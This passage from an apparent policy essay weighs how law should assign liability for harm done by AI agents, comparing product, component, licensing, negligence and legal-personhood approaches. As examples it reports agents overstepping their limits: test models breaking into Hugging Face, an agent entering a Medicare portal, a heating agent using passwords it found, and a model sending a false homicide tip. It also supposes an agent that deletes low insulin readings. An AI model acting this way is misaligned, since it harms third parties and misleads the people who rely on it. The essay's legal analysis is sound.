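Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the proposal covered businesses as victims and any loss that national law recognized, so a European company in Hugging Face's position could have used it, although an ordinary test model might not have counted as high-risk. Victims would still have had to prove carelessness, so the proposal would not have helped anyone harmed by a careful developer. The neighbor could have used it against the landlord, but she would have had to prove that it was careless to give an agent a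 mailbox full of passwords.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. The summer's incidents reopened the argument. According to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026), the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over the issue in a parliamentary debate that October. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new act that would also cover testing and development, the stage at which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

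Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, who runs the Commission's technology policy, has also said the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The Commission has some basis for this view, because since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models and fine them.

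But fines go to the public purse and do not compensate people whose pipes burst. The argument doesn't split neatly along party lines. Axel Voss, a centre-right German who steered the 2020 resolution through Parliament, is among those who say the recent incidents exposed gaps in the law.

### Making the AI itself responsible

The remaining possibility is to make the AI itself answer for what it does. Corporations aren't human, yet they can own property, sign contracts and lose lawsuits. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons". An AI system with legal personhood could hold money or an insurance policy, and a victim could claim against it without arguing about who had employed or kept it.

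Roman law offers a partial precedent for giving an AI system its own assets. A slave had no legal personality but could run a business with a fund that the master had set aside, and creditors could generally recover from the master up to the value of that fund. With AI, such a limit could leave victims to bear most of their losses. If the heating agent held €5,000 of its own, the neighbor with €40,000 of damage would recover an eighth of her loss, and the builder would not have to use any of its other money to compensate her. A law could require a larger fund, but the company would have to supply it. Requiring the company to carry insurance would achieve the same result more simply.

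Punishing an AI agent would achieve little, because its developer can delete one copy and start an identical one a second later. Krook also rejects holding agents responsible for crimes, mainly because it would be impractical.

In the United States, Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and features of the natural environment. The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophes also states that AI is not a legal person, so that a developer cannot tell victims to sue the model instead.

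In their proposal for "law-following AI," O'Keefe et al. (2025) argue that developers should design agents used in high-stakes settings, such as government, to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. These agents would be loyal to the people they work for only within those limits. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that the law should treat agents as "legal actors" that have duties but no rights or legal personhood. An agent would not own anything or go to court, but it could break the law in its own right.

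This would answer the logical objection to the employer rule. If the law prohibited AI agents from entering computers without permission, the agent that broke into the Medicare portal would have committed a wrong, and a court could hold OpenAI responsible for it without imagining a human in the agent's place. Courts would still have to decide what counts as intent in an AI. But they would often have better evidence than they do with people, because an agent's written reasoning may include its plan.

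Giving an agent a legal duty doesn't ensure that it will obey. OpenAI did not want its agents to break into other organizations, but they did. The proposal would prevent harm only if training made agents reliably follow the law, or if regulators kept agents out of sensitive work until developers had shown that their agents reliably follow it. Many laws are also too vague for an agent to apply with confidence, which is a good reason to begin with clear prohibitions, such as those on hacking and fraud.

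Building AI agents that follow the law matters most where lawsuits are least effective. Weil (2024) points out in *The Limits of Liability* that governments are often immune from lawsuits, and that officials respond more to political pressure than to damages. If a tax office's AI agent broke into a bank's computers to check people's accounts, the customers might have no claim against anyone, and their best protection would be an agent that refused to do it.

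## Arguments over which classification should lead

Britain puts self-driving cars through vehicle checks, a kind of driving test and company licensing, so a legislature can use more than one classification for AI. It still has to decide which one sets the main duties and which ones cover what the main one leaves out.

### Control and the case for products

The argument for treating AI mainly as a product has four steps:

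1. Whoever can change how a system behaves should answer for the harm it causes.
2. As systems act more on their own, control passes from users to the companies that make them.
3. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can update it, monitor its use and switch it off.
4. Product liability puts the cost of harm on the maker. In Europe the maker remains responsible for as long as it can update the product.

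Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) describe this shift of control towards producers in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*. For example, the landlord who ran the heating agent had no say in how the underlying model treats a password it finds.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, cites the policy writer Dean Ball in objecting that a developer can update a model without being able to predict what it will do. Leicht argues in *AI Is Not A Product* that strict liability improves safety only if someone can reduce the risk, and that otherwise it may just stop companies from releasing agents.

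But a developer can make break-ins rarer without foreseeing a particular one, by restricting permissions, looking for stolen credentials in its logs, or delaying a release. In *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, Li, Faure and Havu (2022) propose a sensible compromise that would make developers strictly liable, but only for risks that current knowledge makes predictable.

Control is a reason to make the developer pay for harm whether or not the AI is a product, so it doesn't show that the AI should be classified as one. Li and colleagues leave open whether developers should come under product liability or a separate strict liability rule. A developer has the most control over a model it is still testing on its own servers, and American product liability probably doesn't apply at that stage.

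A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model. A supporter of the product approach can reply that the developer chose to publish, and that courts sometimes hold manufacturers liable for dangers that others add. Sharkey cites *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the US Supreme Court held that a turbine maker could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos in parts that another company added later. This reply is good when the developer had reason to expect the danger, but much weaker when a stranger has retrained the model for a purpose nobody anticipated.

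### Hazard lists and the case for components

The reliability of a safety certificate depends on how complete its list of hazards is. Engineers can write a nearly complete list for a reactor controller or an insulin pump. Where such a list is possible, the component approach should lead, because it prevents injuries that a product liability claim could only compensate.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, writes that the developer of a narrow model can foresee most misuse because the model works in one field, while the possible misuses of a general model are too varied to foresee or insure against. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet and steal the money in it. Each lesson could be harmless, so testing the lessons one by one would find nothing wrong.

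An engineer might answer that the list should cover actions instead of uses. People may give an agent many jobs, but it can do damage only through a few dozen kinds of action, such as logging in, deleting, paying and sending, and engineers could certify a limit on each.

Limits on actions work for acts that are wrong whatever the job, such as using a password that the user did not supply, but not for acts that are usually innocent. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false homicide tip through a web form, which people also use for ordinary tasks such as booking a dentist appointment. Such limits make an agent safer, but an assessor can't tell from them how much danger is left, which a certificate must include.

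The argument also depends on what "narrow" means. The heating agent had one job, but it could read old emails and reach the thermostat next door. A version that could adjust only the landlord's own boiler would have a short list of hazards, and an assessor could certify it even if it contained a general-purpose model. Regulators should therefore judge narrowness by what a system is able to do, regardless of what its seller says it is for. Builders would then have a reason to cut permissions, because a system with fewer permissions would be cheaper to certify.

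### Open-ended work and the case for licensing

Some work calls for judgment in situations nobody has described beforehand. No test before use can cover all of them, so the quality of the work can be judged only from a record of decisions. Someone independent has to review that record and be able to restrict or withdraw permission to do the work, as licensing boards already do for doctors.

American device regulation has moved partly in this direction. According to The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*, which summarizes an article by Sharkey, the FDA's traditional system would require a maker to apply again for each change to its device. That works very badly for software that keeps learning, so the agency is relying more on monitoring devices after release.

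The main objection to licensing is that supervision over time doesn't require treating the AI as an operator. The FDA, for example, can monitor software for years while treating it as a device.

Licensing AI systems as operators still has two advantages. A licence covers the work a system does, so it can apply to a system that nobody sells, such as a triage agent that a hospital built for its own patients. A licensing board can also act on a pattern of poor decisions without first finding what is wrong with the software. These advantages matter most in a field like medicine, where a board knows what good work looks like, and less for a general agent, because no board could write a full scope of practice for it.

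### Negligence without a classification

Ramakrishnan thinks much of this debate is unnecessary. Negligence depends on how a company behaved, so a court can apply it without classifying the AI system. It is also the only kind of tort liability that already clearly applies to AI developers.

His best evidence is a set of cases that product liability misses because no one sold or distributed anything:

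- An employee steals a dangerous model that the developer failed to guard.
- A spy intercepts a model on its way to a government laboratory for testing. Such journeys are not fanciful, since OpenAI staff once took a model's weights to the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory in locked metal briefcases.
- A developer lends a model to an outside tester without checking the tester's staff, and one of them misuses it.

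In each case a victim could argue that the developer was careless.

Ramakrishnan also worries that product law may focus jurors on a model's design rather than the company's conduct. In a design claim, a California judge tells jurors to consider the cost of a safer design. But training finds a model's weights by trial and error, and the real complaint may be that the company skipped a test or that its staff ignored an alert. Under a negligence instruction, jurors would consider that conduct directly.

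Negligence is known to be hard to prove, and many experts who could explain an AI developer's mistakes used to work for one or depend on developers for access to models. Ramakrishnan would therefore let a victim's case go to the jury if the victim shows only that the model clearly malfunctioned, for example by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Courts already allow a similar inference when an accident is of a kind that usually results from carelessness. A bolder version would make the developer prove that it had been careful.

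A second gap is that negligence law mostly doesn't cover purely financial losses. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts borrow from criminal law and recognize a duty to take care that an agent doesn't do anything that would be fraud or hacking if a person did it. That duty could help Hugging Face recover its clean-up costs if courts applied it to models under test. But judges would have to adopt both changes, and many are reluctant to create new duties.

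Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law can't hold a developer liable for harm that no precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. He quotes a British judge who said that if cricket can't be played on a ground without substantial risk to passers-by, "it should not be played there at all". This is a good answer when the risk outweighs the benefit of release. When the benefit is greater, releasing the model is reasonable, and the neighbor whose pipes burst still pays for the damage herself.

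Ramakrishnan does not avoid classification completely either. To decide whether a model has malfunctioned, a court would compare it either with a person who broke the law, treating it as an operator, or with what the public expects of it, treating it as a product. The classifications would still affect the evidence, though they would no longer decide who can sue.

### Effects that no single product causes

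Leicht objects to product rules for the opposite reason, arguing that they are too narrow. The abilities that make a model a good tutor for children also make it useful to criminals, and nobody can remove one use without damaging the other, so someone has to weigh the two together. A person who sues over an injury has no reason to consider the thousands of people the system helped, and a regulator responsible for scams looks only at that harm.

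Some harms also build up across many products. Leicht's example is the argument that smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health. If that is true, a safety review of the first iPhone or of any single app would not have revealed the harm. Product rules also do little about a developer that rushes a release because a rival is close behind.

Leicht would instead regulate what goes into AI: the companies that build it, and who controls the data, computing power and models. This approach covers unreleased models, an advantage after the Hugging Face breach. He accepts that it would allow "some preventable near-future harms", including scams and crimes.

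That concession is the weak point. Rules about computing power would not help the neighbor with the burst pipes, and the overall benefits of AI are unlikely to make up for her loss. Product liability was never meant to settle questions about society as a whole. Courts compensate pedestrians hit by cars without deciding whether cities should have cars. A judge applying the risk-utility test does weigh benefits, but only those of the design in dispute.

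Leicht could reply that legislators have limited time and political capital, so a large product law may keep them from passing more important rules. That supports putting a law about developers first, but it is a poor reason to leave victims without a claim, since courts can hear product claims under existing laws.

### Approval first, lawsuits afterwards

Sharkey, who wants courts to treat most general-purpose AI as a product, would eventually also have regulators review it before release. Her model is again medicine. When lawsuits reveal a danger that a drug's trials missed, the manufacturer takes the new evidence to the FDA, which can change the warnings or add requirements. For AI, she would start with product liability alone until regulators know enough to write approval rules.

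Approval can block some lawsuits, though. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Supreme Court held that full premarket approval shields a device's manufacturer from most product liability claims under state law. Devices cleared through the shorter 510(k) route don't get this protection. Sharkey would let a claim proceed if it raises a risk that the agency did not weigh. Suppose regulators approved the clinic's insulin agent after weighing the risk of a wrong dose, but not the risk that the agent would delete low readings. A patient who received a wrong dose might have no claim, but one harmed by the deleted readings would.

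Goal-directed misbehavior would often pass this test, because it usually takes a form that the reviewers did not expect. But a developer could list "the agent may pursue its goal by unintended means" among the risks in its application. Unless courts asked whether the agency had evidence about the particular behavior, that sentence could block every later claim.

Ramakrishnan doubts that lawsuits produce information, an assumption on which the rest of the model depends. If a company tests for a danger and finds one, it creates evidence for its opponents and exposes itself to punitive damages, so the threat of lawsuits can discourage testing.

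Lawsuits probably help reveal what companies already know, but also discourage them from learning more. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week, and the public might never have heard that claim without a lawsuit. OpenAI says its testing was thorough. Makers of toxic chemicals, meanwhile, have long had reason to avoid studying their own products.

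Regulators can fill that gap by requiring tests. Ramakrishnan also suggests that a developer that harms someone should pay extra damages if it failed to discover and disclose the incident. A developer that found a break-in on its own would then be better off than one that never checked. But he concludes that liability isn't enough and that AI urgently needs regulation before harm occurs. His policy position is therefore close to Sharkey's, though they disagree about products.

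### Who can prevent the harm, and who can pay

Economists compare these rules by how much harm each prevents and at what cost. Li and colleagues distinguish how carefully a company does something from how much of it the company does. Negligence and strict liability can lead a company to take the same care, as with the insulin precautions, but only strict liability gives it a reason to do less of the activity, because it must pay for the accidents that still happen.

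Suppose an agent with every worthwhile safeguard still causes an average of five cents of harm per session. Some sessions are worth only two cents more to customers than they cost to run, so society would be better off without them. Under strict liability, the developer would add the five cents to its price, and customers would stop buying those sessions. Under negligence, the sessions would continue because a careful developer owes nothing.

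Li and colleagues conclude that developers should face strict liability, since they know the design and can usually make it safer at the lowest cost. They would apply the same rule to companies that keep a system running in the background, for example by supplying its data. They would hold most deployers liable only for fault, but a deployer with real control over a very dangerous system would also face strict liability.

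They also reject the idea of looking for a single party that should pay. In the frozen house, the developer could have trained the model differently, and the landlord could have kept old passwords away from the agent. If, as Sharkey suggests, a court made only the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost pay, the other party would have less reason to be careful.

Insurance complicates the case for strict liability. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could raise potential victims' own cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. Logue argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that liability without fault makes sense only if the company can reduce or insure the risk that remains after reasonable care. The company behind an AI financial adviser, for example, shouldn't have to pay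 whenever the stock market falls, because it can neither reduce nor insure that risk.

All these incentives weaken when the harm could exceed what the company is worth. Weil's punitive damages are meant to solve this problem. If a firm worth $1 billion runs an AI system with a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm, the expected harm is $200 million, but the firm expects to lose only $10 million, which is 1% of its worth.

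The table shows which safeguards the firm would buy if a court required each one, excused a firm that had it, and always found against a firm that didn't.

| Safeguard | Expected harm prevented | Under strict liability | Under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million to halve the risk | $100 million | Buys it, because it cuts the firm's expected loss by $5 million | Buys it, because it removes the whole $10 million |
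| $8 million to halve the risk | $100 million | Skips it, because it saves only $5 million | Buys it, because it saves $10 million |
| $50 million to remove the risk | $200 million | Skips it, because it saves only $10 million | Skips it for the same reason |

Negligence gives a firm more reason to adopt the $8 million safeguard, because a firm that meets the standard escapes liability completely. Ramakrishnan makes the same point with a developer worth less than $1 trillion, which can release a model with a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, or release it more profitably with a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

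The victims may prefer strict liability. If the firm buys the $8 million safeguard and the disaster happens anyway, they get nothing under negligence, but under strict liability they would share the firm's $1 billion, or 5% of their losses.

Neither rule gets the firm to buy the $50 million safeguard, although it would prevent harm worth four times as much. A regulator could refuse permission until the firm had installed it. Compulsory insurance might also work, since an insurer covering the full $20 billion would face the whole $200 million and could demand the safeguard. Li and colleagues call the case for compulsory insurance against such new risks debatable, and insurers have little experience on which to base their prices.

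A firm that has already caused more damage than it can pay for is especially dangerous. Ramakrishnan points out that such a firm has little left to lose, so it may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to cover the damage before a court rules.

### The American dispute

In Washington the argument is mostly about timing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reports that Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks think existing liability law works better than new rules. This position treats AI as a product because its creator would pay for any harm it causes.

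Lawsuits have advantages over approval rules. A regulator has to understand a new model before anyone uses it, while a court can wait to see what went wrong. Reviews could also delay useful systems. And AI expertise is so concentrated in the leading companies that a regulator might depend on the firms it regulates. This is one reason Ramakrishnan wants to keep lawsuits even if Congress adopts approval rules.

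Existing law leaves many victims of AI agents without a good claim, especially when nobody intended the harm and the loss is only money. Victims also need to know what happened to them before they can sue. The White House seems to recognize these problems. In October its new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

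On the other side, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It too treats AI as a product, but one that needs clearance like a new drug. The SAFE AI Act draft, which has one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. That is closer to licensing, although the government would supervise the developer, not the AI itself. Both proposals would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models, and neither was law in early December. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

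The administration has its own version of prior review. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not require licensing. But the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026 on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, companies can't easily plan for the review and outsiders can't judge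 its quality.

The Hugging Face breach brings out the differences, because the models did the damage before OpenAI had released them.

| Approach | What it assumes AI is | Would it have applied to the Hugging Face test? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits under existing law | A product whose maker pays for harm | Probably only through a negligence claim |
| Voluntary framework | A product that the government may inspect before release | Perhaps, if OpenAI had already handed over a model that was close to release |
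| MONITOR Act | A product that needs approval before release | Probably not, because OpenAI was still testing the models |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Work by a developer under continuing supervision | Possibly, if evaluators inside OpenAI had been able to see the test |

None of the four treats AI mainly as a component. That makes sense for general-purpose models, whose hazards nobody can list, but it means the dispute is of little use to makers of narrow systems such as reactor controllers, for which certification works best.

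Ramakrishnan has changed sides. In 2024 he argued in The Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks they are appearing and that lawsuits can no longer be the main safeguard. The ability-to-pay calculation supports his current view for the largest harms but not for the frozen pipes. A developer could easily pay the €40,000, and a government review of the model might never have tested a thermostat.
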